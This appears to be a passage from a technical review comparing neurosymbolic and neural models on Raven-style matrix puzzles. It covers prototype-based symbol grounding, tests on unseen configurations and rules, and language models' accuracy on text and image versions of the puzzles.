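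Another remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the image from the symbols. This needs no labels, but it makes the model larger and harder to train, and it is often impractical for real street scenes. It stops the frontend from giving two digits the same name, because the symbol would then not determine which one to draw. However, the second network can also learn the wrong names, so the remedy would not rule out a one-to-one relabelling of the digits or a reversed size scale in RAVEN. Replacing the second network with a fixed drawing program would rule out the reversed scale, because the program always draws size 1 as the smallest, but the designer then has to specify the symbols' meanings by hand.

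Prototypes need very few labels. The network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype for a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image x shows concept c is then proportional to

exp(−‖z(x) − p(c)‖²),

where z(x) is the image's vector and p(c) is the prototype. An image that looks like the labelled 4 will therefore tend to count as a 4, even if some other reading would also give the right sum.

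Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added prototypes to DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. They measured concept recognition by F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false detections. With one labelled example per concept, the score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition task designed to have shortcuts, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, which uses coloured shapes.

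Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, obtained a similar improvement with a different training method. Their model stores readings that fit the answer and uses the prototypes to find which best match the images. With one labelled example per concept, it read 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd correctly, against 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible readings without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. The new method also needs no loss designed for each task, and it cut training time per pass through the data by up to half compared with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's.

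Prototypes work only if images of the same concept have similar vectors. This is plausible for digits and simple shapes but less so for street scenes, and in Marconato and colleagues' comparison, prototypes did not prevent all shortcuts in BDD-OIA. Prototypes should work well on RAVEN's drawings. If training includes progressions, the derivation above suggests that labelling a single size would be enough to rule out the reversed order. For an attribute with five values, such as type, the labelled value must not be the middle one, because reversing the order leaves it unchanged.

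When none of these remedies is available, a model can at least be trained to indicate which symbols are ambiguous. The bears method trains several frontends, encouraging them to find different readings that all give correct answers, and averages their predictions, so confidence is low where the readings differ. Five to ten frontends are usually enough, according to Marconato and colleagues, but training them all takes several times the compute. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single model that fills in the symbols step by step, and its uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those from bears. Neither method removes the shortcuts, but without such methods, models tend to be very confident even about symbols that they have grounded badly.

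PrAE's frontend could not represent uncertainty about a reversal even if training encouraged it, because it gives separate probabilities for each panel. For a row that might be (1,2,3) or (6,5,4), it should assign half the probability to each. The closest it can get is to give the first panel an equal chance of 1 and 6, the second 2 and 5, and the third 3 and 4. This allows eight equally likely rows, six of which, such as (1,5,3), are not progressions, so the backend would assign three quarters of the probability to rows that violate the rule.

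A good report of ambiguity also shows which labels are worth collecting. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four images and eight possible readings, where a person only needs to provide the true labels of two well-chosen images to identify the correct reading.

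## Tests on unseen layouts, rules and attribute combinations

If a frontend grounds its symbols correctly, a split model should keep working when the puzzles change. A triangle is still a triangle in another part of the panel, and addition works for colours as well as for sizes. Researchers have tested this by training models on a single configuration, and by leaving whole relations or particular attribute-rule pairings out of training. Split models usually won by a wide margin. But they also contained knowledge about numbers and rules that their competitors lacked, so the margin does not directly measure what the split contributes.

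### Training on one configuration

Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE and nine neural networks on 2x2Grid puzzles alone and tested them on all seven configurations. They chose 2x2Grid because it has enough rules for every attribute and few enough object arrangements to keep PrAE's calculations manageable. The table gives scores for PrAE and two of the networks, with RAVEN first and I-RAVEN second. Human participants took only the RAVEN version.

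| Configuration | PrAE | CoPINet | WReN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x2Grid (used in training) | 78.60% / 85.35% | 61.55% / 31.10% | 29.60% / 20.50% | 81.82% |
| Center | 76.50% / 90.45% | 49.45% / 24.50% | 8.65% / 14.25% | 95.45% |
| 3x3Grid | 28.55% / 45.60% | 52.15% / 25.35% | 9.75% / 15.70% | 79.55% |
| Left-Right | 90.05% / 96.25% | 68.10% / 20.60% | 4.40% / 13.75% | 86.36% |
| Up-Down | 90.85% / 97.35% | 65.40% / 19.85% | 5.00% / 13.50% | 81.81% |
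| Out-InCenter | 48.05% / 63.45% | 39.55% / 19.00% | 5.70% / 14.15% | 86.36% |
| Out-InGrid | 42.60% / 60.70% | 34.55% / 19.45% | 5.90% / 12.25% | 81.81% |
| Average of all seven | 65.03% / 77.02% | 52.96% / 22.84% | 9.86% / 14.87% | 84.41% |

With the training configuration included, PrAE's average is 12 points above CoPINet's on RAVEN and 54 points above on I-RAVEN. Over the six new configurations alone, PrAE averaged 62.8% on RAVEN and 75.6% on I-RAVEN, while CoPINet averaged 51.5% and 21.5%.

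CoPINet's fairly good transfer on RAVEN is more likely due to the flaw in RAVEN's answer sets than to the network's contrast mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues credit. In every configuration, the right answer is the candidate whose attribute values are most common among the answer choices, so a network that has learned to find that candidate in 2x2Grid can also find it in other configurations. On I-RAVEN, which doesn't have this flaw, CoPINet's advantage over the other networks mostly disappears.

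The same flaw could explain why WReN scored far below chance (12.5%) on RAVEN only. WReN scores each candidate separately, and on an unfamiliar configuration it may give higher scores for something irrelevant, such as larger or darker objects. RAVEN's wrong candidates each change one attribute of the right answer, so at least one will usually have larger or darker objects and would score higher. Attribute values are spread more evenly across I-RAVEN's candidates, so the same bias would pick the right answer about as often as chance.

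On I-RAVEN, the nine networks had learned little that they could transfer. Even on new puzzles from their training configuration, the best network, SRAN, which Hu and colleagues introduced together with I-RAVEN, scored only 38.3%. CoPINet scored 31.1%, and the other seven scored at most 20.5%. SCL, which was not among the nine, would have been a stronger baseline, since it scored 68.9% on the same configuration when Hersche and colleagues trained it on the same number of puzzles.

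The new configurations also differ in difficulty from the one PrAE trained on, so its scores don't show how much accuracy it loses simply because a configuration is new. PrAE scored higher on Left-Right and Up-Down than on its training configuration, because those panels contain fewer objects. On RAVEN's 3x3Grid, with up to nine objects, it scored 28.55%, well below CoPINet and people. Zhang and colleagues write that PrAE beat people on three configurations. This is true of its I-RAVEN scores, but people took RAVEN, where PrAE beat them only on Left-Right and Up-Down.

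A new configuration also differs less from the training data for PrAE than for a network that receives whole panels. PrAE's designers specified where objects can appear in each configuration, and a sliding window presents those regions one at a time. The frontend processes a Left-Right panel as two image regions that look much like regions of a 2×2 grid, and the backend applies the rules it already has. Out-InCenter is an exception because its objects overlap, which changes how they look.

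Camposampiero and colleagues trained ARLC only on 2x2Grid and gave it the true attributes, so perception played no part in the results. Its learned rules transferred almost without loss, scoring within two percentage points of hand-programmed rules in all seven configurations. On 3x3Grid, for example, the learned rules scored 80.0% and the hand-programmed rules scored 81.7%.

An earlier version, which was closer to Learn-VRF and still had separate rules for each row, transferred less well. After training on 2x2Grid, it scored two to six points lower on the four configurations without grids than Learn-VRF did after training on each configuration separately. Using one set of rules for all rows, and then a longer formula, made up the difference. All these versions separated perception from reasoning, so the improvement must have come from the form of the rules.

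Camposampiero and colleagues also note that PrAE's 71.1% on I-RAVEN, cited in the earlier comparison of monolithic and split models, comes from training on 2x2Grid alone. NVSA and SCL were trained as separate copies, one for each configuration. NVSA's 17-point lead over PrAE in that comparison is therefore partly due to this difference in training.

### Leaving out whole relations

The tests that Zhang and colleagues built for ALANS change the rules instead of the configuration, which is always 3x3Grid. The systematicity test holds out some variants of each type of relation from training. The productivity test trains models on progression and tests them on arithmetic, and the localism test does the reverse. Each test has 10,000 puzzles, with 6,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the best version of the model and 2,000 for the final score.

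Zhang and colleagues compared ALANS with eight monolithic networks. The table lists five of these, with scores for RAVEN-style candidates first and I-RAVEN-style second. LEN is another network designed for matrix puzzles, and ALANS-Ind is ALANS without its algebra. The three omitted networks averaged below 30% with either kind of candidates.

| Model | Systematicity | Productivity | Localism | Average |
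|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 27.35% / 14.20% | 27.05% / 20.70% | 23.05% / 17.45% | 25.82% / 17.45% |
| LEN | 40.15% / 17.40% | 42.30% / 19.70% | 39.65% / 20.15% | 40.70% / 19.08% |
| WReN | 35.20% / 15.00% | 56.95% / 17.95% | 38.70% / 19.70% | 43.62% / 17.55% |
| SCL | 37.35% / 24.90% | 51.10% / 22.20% | 47.75% / 29.95% | 45.40% / 25.68% |
| CoPINet | 59.30% / 18.35% | 60.00% / 29.10% | 60.10% / 31.85% | 59.80% / 26.43% |
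| ALANS-Ind | 52.70% / 52.80% | 36.45% / 32.10% | 59.80% / 50.70% | 48.65% / 45.20% |
| ALANS | 78.45% / 64.80% | 79.95% / 65.55% | 80.50% / 65.90% | 79.63% / 65.42% |

(The first average for ALANS-Ind is the published one, but its three scores actually average 49.65%. The difference does not affect any comparison here.)

ALANS led every network by at least 18 points on every test, and by at least 34 with the I-RAVEN-style candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks very probably learn from visual appearance instead of the underlying algebra. This inference depends on how well each network handles relations it has trained on, because a network that solves few familiar puzzles will also solve few unfamiliar ones.

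The same paper also tested the models on ordinary I-RAVEN, with every relation present in training. On 3x3Grid, CoPINet scored 31.9%. It had learned little about the rules, so its score fell by only about five points when the relations were new. SCL and ALANS scored similarly on familiar relations, at 69.9% and 72.9%, but on unfamiliar ones SCL lost 44 points and ALANS lost less than eight, as the generalisation claim predicts.

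However, the models in the ordinary test were trained on the full dataset, which has up to seven times as many training puzzles as each of the special tests. When Hersche and colleagues trained SCL on 6,000 puzzles from I-RAVEN's 3x3Grid, it scored 43.0%. Measured against that score, the new relations account for about 17 points of SCL's drop, which is less than half of it, and the smaller training set accounts for the rest. The special tests lack a simple control, in which every model trained on a test's 6,000 puzzles is also tested on puzzles with the same relations.

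### What remains without the algebra

ALANS-Ind is the most informative model in the table because it separates perception from reasoning but lacks ALANS's way of representing numbers. It has the same kind of frontend as ALANS, the same named attributes and the same method of finding an operator for each puzzle. It differs only in learning an unrelated matrix for every value.

If separating perception from reasoning is enough for generalisation, ALANS-Ind should still beat the monolithic networks, but whether it does depends on the style of answer candidates. With RAVEN-style candidates, it averaged about 11 points less than CoPINet and only slightly more than SCL. With I-RAVEN-style candidates, it averaged 45.20%, almost 19 points more than CoPINet. The results differ mainly because CoPINet lost more than half its score when the candidates changed, whereas ALANS-Ind lost three or four points.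 The I-RAVEN-style comparison is fairer because CoPINet could exploit the flawed RAVEN-style answer sets.

Even on the fairer comparison, the averages conceal how differently the three tests turned out:

| Test, with I-RAVEN-style candidates | Lead of ALANS-Ind over the best monolithic network | Further gain from the algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 27.9 points | 12.0 points |
| Productivity | 3.0 points | 33.5 points |
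| Localism | 18.9 points | 15.2 points |

On productivity, where a model has to get from progression to addition, the split without the algebra was worth almost nothing. ALANS's formula for values, V(k) = MᵏM₀, explains why the algebra matters so much there. An operator T that expresses addition must satisfy

V(a) T V(b) = V(a + b).

Substituting the formula turns the left side into MᵃM₀ T MᵇM₀. If M₀ has an inverse and T is that inverse, the two cancel and leave Mᵃ⁺ᵇM₀, which is V(a + b). The same operator T therefore gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. This operator exists before the model has trained on any arithmetic puzzles, so during the test ALANS only has to find it from the two complete rows.

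With unrelated matrices, there may be no such operator. If ALANS-Ind encodes the counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the 1×1 matrices 2, 5, 3 and 7, the row (1,2,3) in the running example requires 2 × T × 5 = 3, so T would have to be 0.3. The row (1,3,4) requires 2 × T × 3 = 7, so T would have to be about 1.17. No operator fits both rows, so the model can only use a compromise that fits neither exactly. Larger matrices give more freedom to fit both rows, but nothing in training on progressions makes them suitable for addition.

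Training on arithmetic puzzles improves the matrices, because the model can solve these puzzles only if one operator fits many sums. This would explain why ALANS-Ind did much better on localism (50.70%) than on productivity (32.10%). It also did well on the systematicity test, where the training puzzles include some variants of every type of relation.

The ablation does not perfectly isolate the effect of separating perception from reasoning. ALANS-Ind still benefits from the designers' list of attributes, a frontend that examines objects one at a time, and labels for the type of each relation, any of which could explain its lead over the monolithic networks. The change may also have harmed perception, since the frontend learns through the backend, and a backend that fits the rules badly gives it a poorer training signal. Giving ALANS-Ind the true attributes would settle this, as it did for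 the full model, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

### Familiar rules on unfamiliar attributes

A milder kind of novelty is a familiar rule applied to an attribute it never governed in training. For example, a model might have trained on progressions in size and colour, and on triangles and squares under other rules, but never on a progression in type. Hersche and colleagues tested NVSA on such cases in I-RAVEN's Left-Right configuration. For each pairing of attribute and rule, they trained the model only on puzzles without that pairing and tested it only on puzzles with it, which left 2,622 to 3,437 puzzles for training and 803 to 1,117 for testing.

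Camposampiero and colleagues ran a similar test on Center with the true attributes as input. They compared ARLC with models including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network with no built-in rules.

| Pairing left out of training | CoPINet (images) | NVSA (images) | MLP (true attributes) | ARLC (true attributes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type, constant | 25.1% | 100% | 14.8% | 100% |
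| Type, progression | 36.2% | 81.8% | 14.9% | 98.6% |
| Type, distribute three | 32.9% | 100% | 30.2% | 99.7% |
| Size, constant | 37.2% | 100% | 22.8% | 100% |
| Size, progression | 36.2% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Size, distribute three | 36.4% | 100% | 47.0% | 99.6% |
| Size, arithmetic | – | 77.8% | 46.6% | 99.6% |
| Colour, constant | 38.8% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Colour, progression | 35.8% | 81.7% | 60.5% | 100% |
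| Colour, distribute three | 29.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Colour, arithmetic | – | 80.9% | 48.9% | 99.8% |

LEN, the other network in the NVSA comparison, scored between 22.0% and 29.4%. Learn-VRF did about as well as ARLC. The language model GPT-3 scored between 65.8% and 94.7% on the text version. It had not been trained on these puzzles, so no pairing had been left out for it.

Hersche and colleagues describe NVSA's lower scores on progression and arithmetic as minor losses. They may be more serious, because a model can do well on this test without being able to handle the new pairing. A Left-Right puzzle has six attributes, three for each side, and I-RAVEN's eight candidates normally vary three of them. Suppose a model predicts five attributes perfectly but cannot predict the sixth. If the sixth is not among the three that vary, the model still finds the right answer. If it is, two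 candidates remain and the model must pick one at random. Assuming the three are chosen at random, the model will be right about 75% of the time. NVSA's four lowest scores, between 77.8% and 81.8%, are not far above that. The ALANS tests are stricter in this respect, because they hold out relations for all attributes at once.

The relabelling argument from the previous section explains some of the pattern. RAVEN has no arithmetic on type, so removing type progressions leaves only constant and distribute three, which cannot determine the order of the shapes. NVSA did badly in this case, as expected. Size still has arithmetic when its progressions are removed, and NVSA scored 100% on those progressions. But colour has arithmetic too, and NVSA scored only 81.7% on colour progressions. Hersche and colleagues suggest more generally that NVSA needs progression and arithmetic in training to learn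 all the values properly.

The comparison between ARLC and the MLP isolates reasoning better because both models received the true attributes instead of images. When every pairing was present in training, the MLP scored 97.6% on Center, almost as high as ARLC. Its average over the eleven pairings missing from training was 42%. True attributes are therefore not enough for generalisation, which agrees with Li's finding that a transformer given perfect symbols failed on rules missing from training.

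ARLC passes this test almost automatically. It has one set of rules for all attributes and encodes their values in the same way, so colour 3 and size 3 are the same vector. Once it has learned progression from sizes, it can apply the rule to colours without further training, even though the training set never pairs progression with colour.

That advantage shrinks if a neural network has to propose the rule. Sun and colleagues gave the reasoning part of Rel-SAR the same test, also with true attributes. It scored at least 97.9% on every missing pairing for type and size, but only 96.8%, 89.5%, 86.4% and 70.7% for colour. (The lowest score may belong to either distribute three or arithmetic, because the columns for these rules appear to be swapped relative to Camposampiero and colleagues' table.) Sun and colleagues suspect that the network cannot transfer a rule from type and size, which have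 five and six values, to colour, which has ten.

A monolithic network can also share its parts between attributes, as SCL does. SCL could not learn the task without this sharing. Wu and colleagues also tested it on unseen analogies and report that its design "greatly improves" generalisation to them. Hersche and colleagues took the LEN and CoPINet scores for their comparison from Wu and colleagues' experiments but left out SCL. NVSA's large lead is therefore over networks that lack SCL's main advantage.

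### Whose knowledge is being tested

In most of these tests, the winning model already contained what the test was supposed to withhold. NVSA's backend has a progression rule for every attribute, so removing progressions in the type attribute from the training puzzles deprives only the frontend of examples. Likewise, withholding configurations from PrAE's training deprives only its frontend. ALANS has no explicit addition rule, but its designers chose an encoding in which one operator performs every addition. ARLC comes closest to a fair test because it learns its rules from puzzles, but its formula can only add and subtract panels.

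Labels are a second source of unfairness, to a degree that varies between the comparisons:

| Comparison | Rule labels for the split model | Labels for the neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| PrAE, new configurations | the rule for each attribute | not specified for each network |
| ALANS, new relations | the type of relation for each attribute | structural annotations for one network, others not specified |
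| NVSA, new pairings | the rule for each attribute | apparently only the right answers |
| ARLC, new pairings | none, but the true attributes | the true attributes |

The difference is fairly clear for NVSA, because Wu and colleagues left methods that use extra labels out of their experiments. In the ALANS comparison, ResNet+DRT is the only network known to have received more than the right answers, in its case annotations of how each panel is composed. On average, it did slightly better than the plain ResNet with one kind of candidate answers and slightly worse with the other. CoPINet's designers originally trained it on right answers alone.

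Rule labels differ from annotations of a panel's structure, though, and can help a monolithic network considerably. Barrett and colleagues' WReN improved from 62.6% to 76.9% on familiar PGM puzzles when it was also trained to predict the relations, objects and attributes. Labels are unlikely to account for all of ALANS's 39-point lead over CoPINet, but their share can't be known until the networks are trained with them too.

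Finally, the frontend's attributes and their ranges match those in the program that generated the puzzles. A frontend with exactly six possible sizes has the number of sizes built in, whereas a monolithic network has to learn it. Tests with longer rows and wider attribute ranges, which researchers have run mainly on language models and ARLC, remove some of this advantage.

Defenders of split models can reply that supplying knowledge is the purpose of the design. The PrAE paper lists the difficulty of incorporating knowledge among the faults of monolithic networks. Someone who knows that addition governs the data has no good reason to make a network rediscover it from 6,000 puzzles, and a rule written once can serve every attribute and configuration. People, too, can count and add long before they take the test. On this view, removing the split model's rules to make the comparison fair would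 take away the advantage it was built to have.

The reply works well when the aim is to solve puzzles whose rules are known. It is much weaker support for the generalisation claim, because it attributes the success to the supplied knowledge and treats the split as a convenient place to put it. Results from NVSA point the same way. The model handles many unfamiliar pairings of attribute and rule, where its designers supplied the rules, but its frontend scored 0% on unfamiliar combinations of attribute values with its original encoding. Perception and reasoning were separate in both tests, but the model generalised only where someone had built in a suitable structure.

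Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies the split and the knowledge independently. The ALANS results with I-RAVEN-style candidates already fill three of the four cells:

| | Values generated from zero and a successor | No such structure |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes | ALANS: 65.42% | ALANS-Ind: 45.20% |
| Unnamed vectors | not tested | CoPINet: 26.43%; SCL: 25.68% |

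The comparison lacks a network trained from images to answers whose internal vectors follow ALANS's formula but whose meanings are not set by a designer. Such a network could divide its description of a panel into unlabelled slices, as SCL does, and output a number for each slice. It could then convert each number into a matrix using a shared zero and successor, and look for an operator relating the matrices in each row. For a fair comparison, this network, ALANS, CoPINet and SCL would all need the same training puzzles and either the same rule labels or none. If the new network did about as well as ALANS, the algebraic structure would explain most of ALANS's performance, and the named attributes would matter mainly for transparency. If it scored close to CoPINet and SCL, the named attributes and separate frontend would be contributing something that the algebra alone does not.

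Another approach is to test rules that no designer has written down, such as the earlier rule that the third panel has as many figures as the fuller of the first two. The test should include rows like (2,2,2) and (1,4,4), which together rule out both addition and ALANS's substitute, adding the counts and subtracting one. If a split model learned the rule from such puzzles and then applied it to an attribute the rule had never governed in training, its success could not be due to a ready-made rule.

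## Language models given the symbols as text

A language model can replace the symbolic backend. It receives the correct contents of the panels as numbers and has to find the rules and complete the last row, so its errors cannot come from misreading the pictures. The model is a general neural network that was neither designed for Raven-style matrices nor given a list of rules. If it reasoned as reliably as a symbolic backend, separating perception from reasoning might still be useful, but the reasoning part would not have to be symbolic.

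Text gives a model more than accurate perception, though. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026), which develops matrix puzzles made of sentences, argues that putting a picture into words already solves part of the problem. Describing a RAVEN panel as three numbers involves deciding that type, size and colour matter, leaving out rotation, and putting the shades of grey in order. The designer of a split model makes the same choices, so the comparison between a language model and a backend is reasonably fair here.

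### One attribute at a time

Hersche and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama-3 70B on 500 I-RAVEN puzzles from the Center configuration. They avoided the grid configurations because earlier work had found that GPT-3 could do well on those when given only the last row.

One of their prompts gives GPT-4 the colours in each row of a matrix as numbers and asks it to return only the missing number. The first row is 8, 2, 6, the second is 1, 0, 1, and the third starts with 8, 7. The rule is subtraction, so the answer is 1. GPT-4 answered 6, the number one gets by ignoring the first two rows and counting down from 8 and 7.

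GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how it was prompted. When it received the whole puzzle with its eight candidates and had to choose one, it solved 46.8% of the puzzles. When it had to write the missing panel without seeing the candidates, and a program then picked the closest candidate, it solved 74.8%. Asking about type, size and colour in three separate prompts raised this to 91.4%, and a majority vote over seven attempts raised it to 93.2%.

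Both of the larger gains come from making GPT-4 work more like PrAE, which also predicts the panel before evaluating the candidates and treats each attribute separately. Using separate prompts implicitly gives GPT-4 the information that no rule mixes two attributes. So GPT-4 nearly doubled its score because people supplied some of the structure that a designer builds into a backend.

Even with this help, both models were still weak at arithmetic. With separate prompts and voting, GPT-4 predicted the right value for every attribute with a constant or progression rule and for 99.5% of those with distribute three, but for only 73.6% of those with arithmetic. Llama-3 was right on 45.0% of the arithmetic attributes. Hersche and colleagues found that 32 of GPT-4's 68 errors fit a rule inferred from only part of the matrix, like the countdown above.

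### Longer rows and larger numbers

I-RAVEN puzzles are small and available online with their solutions, so they may be in a language model's training data. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) describe a harder, text-only version that a program can generate afresh. It keeps the single object, the three attributes and the four rule families, but each row has ten panels instead of three, and values can run up to 1,000. The tenth value in a row is the sum of the first nine under the addition rule, and the first value minus the next eight under the subtraction rule.

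They tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models from early 2025 that write long intermediate text before they answer. The table combines their results with those of Hersche and colleagues, who also tested ARLC, the backend that fills slots with panels to add and subtract. The result for ARLC's learned version is an average over five training runs.

| Model | How it answers | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN | Arithmetic, range 1,000 | Whole puzzles, range 1,000 |
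|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | writes each value | 45.0% | 0.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | writes each value | 73.6% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | picks a candidate | 74.4% | 60.8% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | picks a candidate | 74.8% | 65.8% | 82.8% |
| ARLC, programmed | predicts each value | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| ARLC, learned | predicts each value | 99.2% | 95.3% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 could fail at nearly all the arithmetic and still solve three quarters of the puzzles because the eight candidate answers offer only two values for each attribute, so a guess is right half the time. Only size and colour can follow arithmetic, each with a probability of one in four. A model that handles every other rule and guesses on arithmetic therefore gets each of these attributes wrong one time in eight. It gets both right with probability (7/8)² = 76.6%, which matches GPT-4's score.

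The same fact makes the reasoning models look better than they are. GPT-4 had to produce a number out of 1,000 possibilities, so it could hardly succeed by luck. The reasoning models received the candidates and returned only the number of the one they chose, so their arithmetic accuracy must come from the values in that panel, where a random guess is right half the time. The scores are consistent with this. If R1 made mistakes only on arithmetic and got 65.8% of the arithmetic attributes right, it should solve (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.658)² = 83.6% of the puzzles, and it solved 82.8%. The same formula predicts 81.4% for o3-mini, which solved 81.0%.

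A model that works out a share s of the arithmetic and guesses the rest scores s + (1 − s)/2. If the reasoning models did this, R1 worked out about 32% and o3-mini about 22%. Both still did better than GPT-4, even though they had one prompt per puzzle and GPT-4 had 21. Camposampiero and colleagues report that average arithmetic accuracy fell from 80.5% to 63.0% for reasoning models and from 59.3% to 4.4% for the others, but much of that contrast comes from the form of the question. Setting o3-mini to high effort didn't improve its arithmetic accuracy, which was 60.1%, although it wrote 19,449 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle instead of 7,209.

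ARLC with hand-programmed rules does not have this problem. The learned version does worse on whole puzzles than its arithmetic results suggest. It averaged 82.8%, the same as R1, so it must have got many puzzles wrong because of the other rules. Its best training run reached 91.6%.

### New values without retraining

Hersche and colleagues trained ARLC on rows of ten with a range of about 50. For values up to 1,000, they replaced its dictionary, the list of vectors that stand for the values, with a longer one and left the learned weights unchanged.

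One can call this generalisation because the rule carried over. The rule "add the first nine panels" contains no particular value, so a model that has learned it from small numbers can apply it to large ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn's variables are supposed to provide this ability, which a network that had learned a separate category for every value would lack.

One can also call this configuration, because a person adjusted ARLC for the new range, and the vectors in the new dictionary add up correctly by construction, whatever the numbers. Training could not have taught ARLC that 400 and 300 make 700, and it didn't need to. GPT-4 received no such adjustment, although its training data presumably contained most numbers below 1,000 many times.

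Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different parts of the model. ARLC learned which panels to add, and this did transfer, but its ability to add large numbers was built in. The result also doesn't show whether ARLC can generalise to longer rows, because it was given ten extra slots and trained on rows of ten. A stricter test would train it on rows of three and test it on rows of ten, but its slots refer to individual panels, so it cannot express the rule "add all the panels before the last".

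### Irrelevant attributes and blurred values

Perfect attribute values are unrealistic, so I-RAVEN-X can also simulate an imperfect perception frontend. It can give each panel up to ten extra attributes with random values, like the background patterns that an image-recognition network might output. It can also replace each real value with a probability distribution. For example, a size of 851 could be given as 851 with probability 0.78, 852 with 0.21 and 850 with 0.01. The table shows the share of whole puzzles solved at the strongest level of each disturbance.

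| Input, range 1,000 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Blurred values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Either disturbance alone moderately lowered whole-puzzle scores, but the two together brought both models close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Even a single disturbance hurt arithmetic, where accuracy was between 41% and 58% in every noisy condition, about the same as guessing between two values.

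Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have become too complex, or that the models may be unable to keep track of many uncertain quantities. A clean puzzle contains 111 numbers, while the combined version contains nearly 2,900 if the irrelevant attributes are also blurred. Some of o3-mini's attempts may also have reached the token limit, which was usually 25,000, since it averaged 18,482 tokens. A puzzle without a readable answer counted as a choice of the first candidate. R1 used only about 7,100 tokens and did almost as badly, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

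Probabilistic backends normally take blurred values as input. PrAE adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit a rule, and ARLC gets a similar result by representing each panel as a weighted sum of vectors. Suppose that nine blurred values follow an addition rule. At the strongest blurring, the joint probability of the nine true values is only about 8% on average, so the backend cannot be confident of the exact total. But each value can be off by only one and the errors partly cancel, so the prediction spreads over a few numbers near the true sum. The two candidate values usually differ by far more than this spread.

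Irrelevant attributes would also do little harm when they have many possible values. PrAE's backend would apply some rule to a random attribute because it has no option for "no rule". With 1,000 possible values, the resulting prediction would almost never match any of the eight candidates, so it would add the same maximum distance to all of them and leave their order unchanged. With only ten possible values, accidental matches would be common, and the designer would need a way to discard attributes that follow no rule.

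An even simpler way to undo the blurring is to delete the two less probable values. This restores the clean puzzle exactly, because the true value always has more than half of the probability. A short program could do it, yet blurring lowered R1's score by almost 20 points. The models evidently did not find this step or did not carry it out reliably over hundreds of values.

A language model that can run code could write such a program itself. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, recount a similar case with letter-string puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 reached roughly human accuracy once it could execute code, and control experiments suggested that trouble with counting and indexing contributed to earlier failures. This is another way to split the work, with the neural network choosing the procedure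 and a symbolic program carrying it out.

### Text against images

Later models can take the picture directly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten of them on the NeuroCognition benchmark, which includes 200 text matrices and 140 RAVEN puzzles as images, 20 from each of the seven configurations. Each image shows the matrix and the eight candidates together. The image scores below are averages over the configurations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast ran without extended reasoning because it had exhausted their output limits.

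| | RAVEN images | Text, choosing a candidate | Text, writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 56% | 39% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 69% | 56% |
| People | 84% | 43% | 44% |

The best scores on images were 49% for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, and 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These scores are low, because the puzzles' answer sets are flawed and the solution can be found by counting the values in them.

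The text matrices are different puzzles from the visual ones. Each cell contains a string of characters, and the rules concern such things as the number of vowels or whether the characters are in order. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both the change of format and the differences between the puzzles. People found the text version much harder, so the models did not do better on it merely because it is easy. But the human text scores come from only nine participants, and counting vowels may be hard for people for reasons unrelated to abstract reasoning.

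The Center configuration allows a closer comparison. Given a text description and the candidate answers in a single prompt, o3-mini solved 86.6% of I-RAVEN's Center puzzles. Its successor, o4-mini, solved only 25% of RAVEN's Center puzzles when shown them as images, as did GPT-5. The image test used twenty puzzles, too few for a precise estimate, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of over 60 points.

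Much of the trouble probably lies in perception. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on copying fifteen 15×15 grids from images, a task that requires no reasoning. The models got 84% to 91% of cells right when the images showed the cells as text characters, but only 60% to 73% when they showed filled and empty squares. The lower figures overstate the models' ability, because most cells were empty and a model that called every cell empty would have scored between 58% and 89%, depending on the grid. The F1 score fell to between 29% and 39% with squares. A model that cannot tell which cells are filled is unlikely to apply RAVEN's position rules correctly.

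The gap between text and images remained in models released up to late 2025. These results do not show that the gap is permanent, because stronger models have appeared since then, and networks trained specifically on RAVEN, such as Johnny, score over 99% from pixels.

Language models can still fail most puzzles when given them as text. Urgun and Arı (2025), in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, gave four cheaper or older models 1,200 puzzles from RAVEN-FAIR, another corrected version of RAVEN, as structured text without candidate answers. The models had to specify the missing panel so that a program could draw it. With a single attempt per puzzle, GPT-4.1-Mini got 46.9% right and the other three got between 31% and 35%, in the best of five runs.

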